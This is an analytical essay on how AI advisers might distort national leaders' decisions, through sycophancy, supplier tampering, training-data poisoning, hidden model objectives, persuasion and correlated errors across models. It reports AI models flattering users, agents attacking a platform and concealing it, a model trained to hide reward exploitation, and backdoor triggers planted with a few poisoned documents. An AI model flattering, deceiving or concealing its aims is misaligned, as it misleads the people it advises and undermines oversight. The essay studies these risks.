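Training encourages sycophancy partly because it is much easier to measure whether a user liked an answer than whether the advice led to a good decision, as TechFeed notes in a summary of an article for business leaders. The difference is extreme in foreign policy, where a president reacts in seconds but the outcome may take years. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

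TechFeed also describes a 2026 study in the journal Science in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more than people did. Participants who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to resolve their conflicts, yet they rated those answers more highly and trusted the model more. The participants were ordinary users, but a head of government has the same reasons to enjoy agreement and is probably less used to disagreement.

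The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* describes a hypothetical officer who wants to hear that a target is clear of civilians. A sycophantic model confirms it, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Someone could check that claim with a drone, but it is harder to check whether a rival government is bluffing, so a leader may take the model's agreement as evidence. Yarhi-Milo warns in TIME that AI may hand leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

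An AI adviser that sometimes agrees with a leader regardless of the truth can make the leader overconfident. Suppose a president is 60% sure that a rival is bluffing, and asks an adviser who is right 80% of the time. If an honest adviser agrees, the president should become about 86% sure. If the adviser would have agreed whatever the truth was, the president should stay at 60%. If a model gives its honest view half the time and automatically agrees the other half, its agreement should raise the president's confidence to about 69%. A president who mistakes this model for an honest adviser will become 86% sure, 17 points more than the evidence supports, because the president is treating an echo of their own opinion as independent evidence.

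An objection from the same model should still lower the president's confidence to 27%, as an honest adviser's would, because the model disagrees only when it is giving its honest view. A leader with a flattering adviser should therefore discount its praise and take its rare objections very seriously, though in practice people tend to do the opposite.

Long conversations probably make the problem worse. Wildberger, the German digital minister, has described giving a chatbot his unstructured thoughts and asking it to organise them and add two or three more ideas. He then thinks about the reply and starts again, usually four or five times, according to AlgorithmWatch. This is a sensible way to develop a speech, but if each reply leans slightly towards what he has just said, after five rounds he could have a well-organised version of what he believed at the start and think he has tested it.

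An aide's request can also tilt the answer, as changing the minister's name did in AlgorithmWatch's tests. In one test, the prompt came from a policy analyst who wanted replies to two emails received before a parliamentary hearing. The office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, worried that without strong rules on AI the dominant companies would entrench their power. The office of Friedrich Merz, from the centre-right, worried that sweeping rules would burden smaller firms. Both offices wanted an "evidence-based" answer and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation, while the one to Merz's office favoured caution. Both replies gave a confidence level of "medium".

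The emails named different politicians and also stated different worries. The prompt asked for replies that were as helpful as possible to the recipient, which makes flattery more likely. AlgorithmWatch adds that its tests were small and that similar changes sometimes had no effect. The test was still quite realistic in one respect, because an aide who asks for a briefing usually reveals what the minister thinks. Checking the facts wouldn't have exposed the problem, because both replies could have contained only true statements, and neither office would normally have seen the other's reply.

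### The supplier

A supplier can change a model's answers by changing its training, its standing instructions or the sources it searches. Grok's history in 2025 is the best-documented example. In February, users found that it had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, it praised Hitler after another change, and xAI apologised. Days later, users saw a new version search for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians.

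Those episodes could all have been accidents or the work of a single employee, but another change that July was harder to explain that way. After Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects, as The New York Times reported in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). The newspaper also put a set of political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that the answers to more than half had moved to the right by 11 July, five months before Trump questioned Grok in the Oval Office.

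These incidents show that a supplier can change a model's answers to political questions overnight, though they don't show that xAI has ever adjusted an answer to influence a president. The public noticed because the changes were crude and Grok posts its answers to millions of people on a social network. A government version of a model would give its answers in private. If the supplier made the answers slightly more optimistic about a country where it wanted to build data centres, a few hundred officials would see them, and each would see only their own.

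Advertising money could have the same effect, even if no one in charge ordered it. The Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?* reports that Carmem Domingues, a former White House adviser on AI policy, warned that American AI companies might accept such money from foreign adversaries. Users probably couldn't see how it affected the AI's answers.

Suppliers also influence political answers without meaning to. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models two dull policy proposals, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for sharing reports of cyberattacks. He changed only the sentence naming the policy's supporter, which was the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. Each model rated each version ten times on a scale from 0 to 100. He then repeated the experiment, asking for a short reason with each score. The table leaves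 out the European Union, whose scores were close to those for the United States.

| Model | US support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, score only | 80.5 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with a reason | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, score only | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet, with a reason | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini, score only | 85.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini, with a reason | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
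| DeepSeek, score only | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with a reason | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Some of this may be good judgment, since a government has reason to wonder why Russia wants it to join a system for reporting cyberattacks. Chupilkin agrees that trust can affect whether a policy works. But Gemini took almost 50 points off for Russian support when no one had asked it to consider the sponsor. A minister who saw only the score would take it for a judgment on the policy itself.

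Asking for a reason didn't reliably expose the bias, because the request changed the scores. It reduced Gemini's penalty for Russian support and created a large one in DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose scores had barely differed by sponsor. An official who asked DeepSeek to explain its score would therefore have received a more biased answer than one who didn't. The experiment was small and covered only two policies, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

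AlgorithmWatch found a related but stranger effect when it asked models to rate an argument for nuclear power. One model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was credited to an economic research institute, but at 0.58 when it was credited to a foundation that opposes nuclear power, because the model judged it implausible that such a group would say this. Most people would give the argument more weight if an opponent of nuclear power made it. Discounting a claim because it is out of character could be dangerous in foreign affairs. When an ambassador who has been optimistic for years reports that war is coming, a leader should probably listen more closely than usual, but an AI system that discounted the report for this reason would play down the most useful warning the leader had.

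CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* suggests that careful instructions and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) could reduce such leanings. The same methods could also introduce leanings, and a government that buys a finished model does not see the examples or the reasons for choosing them.

### Outsiders

The security expert Bruce Schneier told a panel at Harvard that "as soon as you put any AI system in a position of power", it "will be hacked". He meant any system that makes recommendations to a government. The Harvard Gazette also quotes him as saying that Russian attacks already manipulate the data used to train AI systems.

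A state can carry out such an attack without breaking into any system, by publishing large amounts of text online in the hope that models will absorb it. Models learn from text on the internet, and many also search it before answering. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on a Moscow-based group of websites called the Pravda network, which was publishing millions of articles a year and had few human readers. When NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false stories the network had spread, the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

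That figure probably overstates the danger. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about similar claims and found that only about 5% of the answers repeated the disinformation. The chatbots cited the Pravda sites mostly when asked narrow questions on which better sources had published little, so the researchers blamed gaps in reliable coverage more than successful manipulation.

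This is reassuring for somebody asking about a famous battle, but less so for a foreign ministry, whose officials often need to know about a small militia, a provincial governor or a disputed village. A hostile state could easily write more about such subjects than anyone else. It could also prepare for an invasion years ahead by writing about the place before anyone else takes an interest in it.

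More precise attacks are possible in principle. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the training text of models of several sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Larger models needed no more documents than smaller ones, even though they were trained on far more text. But producing gibberish is much simpler than making a model subtly optimistic about a ceasefire, and gibberish is easy to notice. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could produce the subtler effect.

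An intelligence agency would probably find it simpler to attack the system around the model. Anyone who could edit the model's standing instructions or the documents it searches could influence its advice without changing its training. The leader's staff might trust those documents more than the open internet because they came from the government's own files.

### The model's own aims

The most speculative source of distortion is the model itself. Training may produce a model that behaves as if it has a goal other than what its users or developers wanted, whether or not it has desires. The model may hide this if disclosure would interfere with that goal.

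AI systems have already concealed what they were doing. In summer 2026, nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. They were pursuing a testing objective that people had set, but no one had told them to attack anything. They weren't advising anyone, so this is only indirect evidence about AI advisers. A comparable adviser would be a model that was trained to keep the president satisfied with his briefings and learned to leave out what upset him.

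Marks, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether investigators could detect a model's hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its inner workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send it questions and read the replies, did not. A government that buys access to a commercial model normally has the same limited access as the fourth team.

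Sycophancy is well documented, and suppliers are known to have changed their models' answers to political questions. Nobody has shown that a model has misled a leader to pursue its own goals, so a government with limited time should worry about sycophancy and supplier influence first.

### How far can AI move beliefs?

A distorted adviser does little harm if the leader ignores it, so the risk depends partly on how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight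 paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

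AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no connection with whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

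Leaders who insist on one-page memos may have some accidental protection that leaders who talk directly to a chatbot don't, as long as the caveats stay in the memo.

These results may not apply directly to a president. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger. AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). A president also hears from people he has trusted for decades, who may be more persuasive than a debating champion he has never met. And the AI was instructed to persuade, which most AI advisers presumably aren't.

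AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. By then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This fading is less reassuring for leaders than for voters, because a president may order a raid the day after talking to the AI, and may talk to it again the next day. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

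Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides of a dispute have access to the most persuasive AI, power may shift to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also say that people who hear many relevant facts may end up better informed. That depends on the facts being true, and accuracy varied widely between the models in the study.

### Known and unknown bias

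Leaders have always taken advice from people with interests of their own, and a biased adviser can still be useful. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how useful such an adviser can be in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their standard example adapts easily to a question about defence.

Suppose the threat on a border is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The defence minister knows the number but the president doesn't. The president wants to send a force that matches the threat, and the minister always wants a force larger by b. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual force and the one he wanted. The minister can say anything and faces no penalty for lying.

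If b is 0.1 and the president believed exact reports, the minister would report 0.6 when the threat was 0.5. The president would learn to subtract 0.1, the minister would then report 0.7, and soon the exact figures would be useless. The president can still believe a rougher report. Suppose the minister says only "low" when the threat is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The president then sends a force equal to the average threat in that range, 0.15 for "low" or 0.65 for "high". At a threat of exactly 0.3, the minister wants a force of 0.4, halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which word he uses. Below 0.3 he prefers the smaller force and above it the larger one, so he has no reason to lie.

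The number of distinguishable messages, N, can be no larger than

2N(N − 1)b < 1

allows. With b = 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which is small enough, but three give 1.2. With b = 0.01, seven messages are possible. Once b reaches 0.25, even two are impossible, because the minister would want the larger force however small the threat was. The president then learns nothing and sends 0.5 every time. Even the two messages available at 0.1 are worth having, since they cut the president's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031.

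Many distortions in AI advice are simpler than the minister's. If a model consistently reports every threat 0.1 too high, and not as a strategy, the president can subtract 0.1 and lose nothing. But he has to know the size and direction of the bias. Suppose he knows only that the model is off by 0.2, with either direction equally likely. If it reports 0.6, the true threat level is either 0.4 or 0.8. He has no correction to make, because the two possibilities average 0.6, and asking the model again will produce the same error.

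A captured leader is worse off still, because he doesn't suspect a bias. He treats 0.6 as the true threat level and sees no reason to send a patrol to check, which causes much of the harm. Li and Madarász (2008) found in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* that an adviser with a hidden bias can sometimes communicate more precisely than one with a disclosed bias. But the decision-maker in their model knows that the adviser may be biased and how likely each bias is. A leader who knew that much about an AI adviser would already be asking for a second source, unlike a captured leader.

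Sycophancy is especially hard to correct for because its direction depends on the user. The same model may give one president advice that is too hawkish and the next advice that is too dovish, so a correction learned in one administration could make things worse in another.

### Advice for autocrats

Autocrats have the most to gain from an adviser that isn't afraid of them. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast explained why subordinates echo their superiors' opinions even without the threat of prison. A manager who can't observe the truth has to judge a subordinate's report against his own impression. Because the subordinate is rewarded for matching that impression, he spends effort guessing it and adjusts his report to fit. The manager then loses the independent information he was paying for. An official who can be imprisoned for a wrong guess will presumably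 adjust his report much more.

An AI adviser has no family or career to protect, so it could tell a dictator that his army is badly supplied when no general will. It could also use evidence that doesn't come from frightened officials. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared countries' official growth figures with the brightness of their lights in satellite images taken at night. He estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 3% would be reported as roughly 4%. An autocrat whose AI system analysed the satellite data could learn that his statistical office was exaggerating growth.

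In their Foreign Affairs article *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could reinforce an autocrat's false beliefs. Autocracies suppress the elections and free press that help democratic governments discover their mistakes, and they may hope that AI will fill the gap. But if the data come from censored media and from citizens who hide their opinions, the AI will repeat the regime's own story. The ruler may then take this as independent confirmation and act on it, which will distort the data further.

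There is some evidence that censorship affects what language systems learn. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word associations that software had learned from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with those it had learned from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The Baidu version associated democracy with more negative words. Chupilkin's DeepSeek results, however, don't suggest that the model simply repeats Beijing's view, since Chinese support lowered its scores when it had to give reasons. But those results concern customs platforms, which aren't a sensitive subject in China, and the model might behave differently on Taiwan.

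Which side is right probably depends on where the data come from. Fear of the secret police can distort what survey respondents and regional governors report, but not data from satellites, shipping signals and electricity meters. For example, the Russian government's system for monitoring national projects compares activities and indicators with national goals as the data arrive, according to the expert report from RIA Novosti. If governors supply the indicators, the president may simply receive their exaggerations faster and in a more convincing format.

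Prendergast's argument also applies to the people who build the model. An engineer whose system's answers indicate that the president's war is unpopular has much the same reason to be afraid as an official who tells him so, but can respond more quietly by retraining the system. The engineers' fear would then shape the model's advice, even though the model itself is incapable of fear. Buying a foreign model would avoid reliance on those engineers but expose the president to a foreign supplier, which is one reason Russia and other countries want their own models.

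### Haven't courtiers always done this?

Machiavelli complained that courts were full of flatterers. *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, quotes his explanation that people are so pleased with their own affairs, and so deceived about them, that they find it hard to protect themselves from them. Human advisers can also hide their interests for years, take bribes from foreign states and control who gets to see the leader. The objection that AI has brought nothing new therefore has considerable historical support.

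A leader will find it harder to notice bias in an AI adviser than in a courtier. A leader can often guess which way a courtier leans, because he belongs to a faction, runs a ministry or has family in the arms trade, and his rivals are eager to expose him. A model's leanings may come from a training decision that no one in the government has heard of, and it has no rivals unless someone deliberately brings them in. A model can also flatter many people at once, which a courtier can't do.

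In other respects AI is easier to check than a courtier, because staff can repeat a question with one detail changed. An aide could remove the president's name, reverse the stated worry or change which country supports the plan, much as AlgorithmWatch and Chupilkin did. If the answer changes when it shouldn't, the leader learns that the detail is skewing the advice. This test works well for sycophancy but much less well for poisoned data, which would distort every version of the answer alike.

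Someone still has to run such tests and be willing to report bad results. The US Commerce Department has a small unit that assesses AI models, but it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the unit's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the unit more influence and money, while critics fear officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Prendergast's problem also applies, because testers who report to the president's office may have to tell it that the chatbot the president prefers is flattering him.

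## What happens when rival states consult similar models?

A flattering or mistaken adviser does less damage if the leader also hears from others who make different mistakes. The rulers Weber described relied on this when they convened councils. This protection weakens when council members all use similar models, and if a rival's advisers use them too, both governments may misread the same crisis at the same time.

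### Five advisers and one mistake

Suppose a president asks five advisers whether a neighbour will break a ceasefire, and goes with the majority. Each adviser is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time, much less often than any single adviser. Now suppose the five answer independently half the time, and otherwise all repeat one answer from a shared source that is also wrong 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 13% of the time.

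A standard formula converts this into an effective number of advisers:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Here n is the number of advisers and r is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the advisers always err together. In the example r is 0.5, so the five advisers are worth about 1.7 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand advisers are worth slightly less than two independent ones. The formula is exact when a leader averages numerical estimates, such as probabilities, but only a rough guide when advisers vote.

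The president is most likely to go wrong when the advisers are unanimous. If five independent advisers all agree, there is about one chance in a thousand that they are wrong. With the shared source, the chance is 15%, hardly better than asking one person. A four-to-one vote is much stronger evidence in this example, though most presidents would probably find it less reassuring. The majority then has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, because the dissent shows that the advisers weren't all repeating the shared answer.

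Yarhi-Milo, the Columbia political scientist, worries about this kind of agreement. According to HeadTopics, she expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the military services to rely on the same foundation models, the general-purpose models that suppliers build their products on. She calls the resulting agreement "synthetic consensus". Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the same failure in networks of AI agents.

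Staff can also converge when they do their own thinking but start from the same AI-written draft. Federal News Network's *What happens when everyone in government uses AI the same way?* (2026), a commentary, claims that work across American agencies is already starting to look and sound alike. Staff cuts make this worse, since the people who remain have less time to question how a model has framed a problem. The commentary offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, because agencies that start from the same three options can assess them independently and still not consider a fourth.

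### How similar are the models' mistakes?

Researchers have mostly used multiple-choice exams to study whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

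Two human students would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, because some wrong answers tempt everyone. These figures therefore don't show that the models share a flaw that people lack. But whatever the cause, a leader who wants a second opinion gains little from an adviser that makes the same mistake as the first.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accuracy sometimes mattered more. In the set of 71 models, sharing a company raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while the rate rose by more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the larger set, the company effect was slightly bigger than the accuracy effect. Kim and colleagues also found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.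 The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Two models may usually pick the same wrong answer when both err, but rarely err on the same questions. How often they err on the same questions matters more when a leader asks whether a rival will back down, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that covers both shared errors and matching wrong answers. It starts from the agreement expected by chance. Two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of yes-or-no questions. For any two of the five advisers in the example above, the figure would be 84%. That is halfway from 68% to 100%, so the measure would be 0.5, the same as r. The full version also accounts for the probability a model assigns to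 each possible answer.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. This is a drawback for governments, which will want the most capable models for their hardest questions.

The overlap also makes models less useful for checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, marked more answers correct from a small Qwen model than from a Llama model made by the American company Meta, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

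More recent tests on Colombian law show how correlated errors can affect a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but majority voting offers no way to identify which one. Weaker models can lower the accuracy of a vote even when errors are independent, so correlation may not explain all of the gap between the vote and the best model.

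*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 exam questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. On some, the models' answers varied about as much as random guesses would, while on others all 37 gave the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong for a few of the questions on which they all agreed. Outside an exam, there is no answer key to check against, so agreement among 37 models would look like overwhelming evidence.

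Exams are a poor proxy for strategic advice because strategic questions usually have many reasonable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. A leader looking for ways out of a blockade needs a wider range of ideas, and consulting another company's model may not provide it.

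There is also evidence, however, that models can interpret the same policy differently. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues gave several models the same checklist for analysing AI policy documents. One document was a Biden-era rule on which countries could get access to the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT and Claude picked out its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export-control document. Across the full set, Grok typically put more than 70% of its weight on a single aspect of a bill, and ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several aims. A ministry that consulted both Grok and Claude about a treaty might therefore get two different readings of it.

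The differences did not follow nationality. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, ignored aspects they treated as irrelevant, much as Grok did. In the foreign-policy benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the Chinese model Qwen2 was likewise closest to two American models in how readily it recommended force. When Chupilkin asked DeepSeek to explain its scores for policies with foreign backers, the model wrote that Russian support "may signal ulterior motives" and that Chinese support could raise concerns about data sharing. The American models gave much the same reasons.

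None of these studies gave the same crisis to models from two rival states, with each model advising its own side. The correlation r for rival governments is therefore unknown, though the exam results make a value of zero very unlikely.

### Why do models from different companies err alike?

Companies train most large models on the public web, Wikipedia and digitised books, so a model built in Beijing and one built in California will have learned from many of the same accounts of the Cuban missile crisis. If those accounts make threats look more effective than they were, both models will probably overstate how well threats work.

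Training methods are similar too. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the growing overlap in mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the later stage of training, which rewards answers people like, contributes to the overlap. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and using a different internal design might not be enough to restore diversity. The analysis was too limited to establish the cause.

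Developers also train models on other models' outputs (distillation) because it is much cheaper than paying people to write examples. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. That same month, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Chinese and American models can therefore pick up each other's mistakes, even when the two governments ban each other's products.

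Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using two competing firms that hire from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. Each may do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together may hire worse people than if both had used their staff. This is because the second firm to choose takes the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes in it, instead of judging the remaining candidates independently.

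Kim and colleagues simulated a related problem in hiring, using real résumés. Twenty employers each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the employers' preferences had been random and unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

The same incentive applies to rival governments, though the result about worse hires doesn't carry over directly because they aren't hiring from one pool. A government that gives up the most accurate model for the sake of variety will suffer all the extra errors itself, while its rival gets half the benefit. Two enemies acting sensibly could therefore both choose the best model on the market and end up with the same one, or with two that make much the same mistakes.

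### One forecast for two rivals

Game theorists use the game of chicken to study confrontations in which each side wants the other to back down and neither wants a collision. Suppose countries A and B both send ships to a disputed island. Each leader must stand firm or yield without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
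|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A stands firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A's leader thinks B will yield with probability p. Standing firm is then worth p − 10(1 − p) on average and yielding is worth −(1 − p), so standing firm is better only if p is above 0.9. The same is true for B's leader.

Now suppose both leaders consult the same model, and it gives each a 95% chance that the other will yield. Standing firm looks worth 0.45 to each leader and yielding looks worth −0.05, so both stand firm and both lose 10.

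Neither leader has reasoned badly. The forecast may even have been right when the model made it, because each leader might well have yielded 19 times out of 20 without advice. It became wrong because both acted on it. In this game, the only forecast that both leaders could receive and act on without making it false is exactly 90%, which gives neither a reason to prefer one choice to the other. Both stand firm if the forecast is higher and yield if it is lower.

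Shared errors also raise the risk of a collision without making either adviser less accurate. Suppose each adviser gives its leader an overconfident forecast in a share q of crises, and the leader yields in all the others. The probability that both leaders stand firm at once is

q² + rq(1 − q).

| Correlation of errors (r) | Collisions if each adviser errs in 10% of crises | Collisions if each errs in 1% |
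|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A government that tested only its own adviser would find the same error rate in every row of a column, so it could not tell from those tests which row it was in.

When errors are rare, even a small correlation causes most of the collisions. At an error rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 makes collisions about eleven times more common than they would be with independent advisers. In the table, however, two advisers that err in 1% of crises with a correlation of 0.5 cause about half as many collisions as two independent ones that err in 10%. More capable models could therefore make the world safer even as their mistakes become more alike, which is the trend Goel and colleagues found, but only if the models really are better at this kind of question.

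The harm arises when A asks about B, B asks about A, and the model is too optimistic both times. Many shared errors don't have this form. If a model underestimates only B's resolve, its advice will encourage A to stand firm but not B, so B will probably yield, which is unfair to B but avoids a collision. The country biases in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark are one-sided in this way, with some models recommending force more readily to the United States than to China. If a model is too pessimistic in both answers, both leaders yield and each gets 0, which is better than they would do with most advisers.

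Sycophancy is more dangerous here than a mistaken belief about either country, because it favours whoever is asking. If two rival leaders each hope the other will back down, the same model can encourage both. Two different models would have the same effect if both flatter their users. Governments could therefore make matching errors about each other without sharing any data, supplier or view of the world.

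In a real confrontation, leaders can also talk, wait, or withdraw one ship and see what happens. The size of the loss matters too. If a collision meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, standing firm would be the better choice only if the chance that the rival would yield were above 99%, so a forecast of 95% would make both leaders back down. The example therefore fits a clash between patrol boats, which both leaders expect to survive, better than a nuclear crisis. Even a patrol boat clash can escalate further than either leader expected.

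### When sharing an adviser would help

A shared adviser could also prevent wars. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, both may prefer fighting to a compromise, even though the two estimates add up to 140%. If an adviser gave both leaders its honest estimate, their chances would add up to 100%, and at least one of them would have a reason to negotiate.

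Agreement helps in the game of chicken too. Suppose both leaders ask the model who will back down, and it predicts that A will hold the island, because A's troops are already there, and that B will withdraw. A's leader then stands firm because he expects B to yield, and B's leader yields because he expects A to stand firm, losing 1 instead of 10. The forecast comes true because both leaders believe it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes how rivals can settle on an outcome simply because each expects the other to expect it. A model that both sides trust could supply such expectations where history and geography don't.

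An adviser could also act as a mediator. In 1974, the game theorist Robert Aumann showed how a mediator with no enforcement power could coordinate self-interested players. The mediator picks a combination of moves at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own move. If nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium.

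Here is one for the dispute over the island:

| The mediator tells A to | The mediator tells B to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Yield | 80% |
| Stand firm | Yield | 10% |
| Yield | Stand firm | 10% |

A leader who hears "stand firm" knows that the rival has heard "yield". He gets 1 by standing firm and 0 by yielding, so he obeys. If he hears "yield", there is an eight in nine chance that the rival has also heard "yield" and a one in nine chance that the rival has heard "stand firm". He loses 0.11 on average by obeying and would lose 0.22 by disobeying, because the loss from one collision outweighs the gains from eight wins. Leaders therefore obey whichever advice they hear, and the ships never collide.

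Without a mediator, if the two leaders choose independently and in the same way, the best they can do is each stand firm 10% of the time. They would then collide in 1% of crises, and each would lose 0.1 on average. With the mediator, each averages 0. The mediator must keep each leader's advice secret from the other, because a leader who knew that the rival had also been told to yield would stand firm.

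When two governments consult the same ordinary chatbot, each conversation runs separately, and nothing makes the advice to one government fit the advice to the other. A mediator would work only if both governments knew and accepted the probabilities, trusted that nobody had tampered with the draw, and believed that the other side would obey. States that could agree on all that might be able to agree about the island without a mediator. Joint use of a model for something more modest, such as a common estimate of what both sides would lose in a war, seems easier to arrange.

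### Asking the rival's adviser

A government that knows which model its rival consults can consult the same model. Its analysts could write a question as the rival's staff would, in their language and from their side of the dispute, and ask it a thousand times, which no intelligence service has been able to do with a foreign minister's adviser. They would learn the range of advice the rival's leader is likely to hear and how often the model gives each answer.

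Learning which model a rival uses is worth some effort, because the models in Payne's war games behaved quite differently from one another. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports his labels for them: Claude was a "calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 was "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini was a "madman". A rival who knew that a president relied on GPT-5.2 might think hard before setting a deadline, since that model became much more willing to escalate under one. Some leaders give this information away, as Kristersson did when he told a newspaper which two services he uses.

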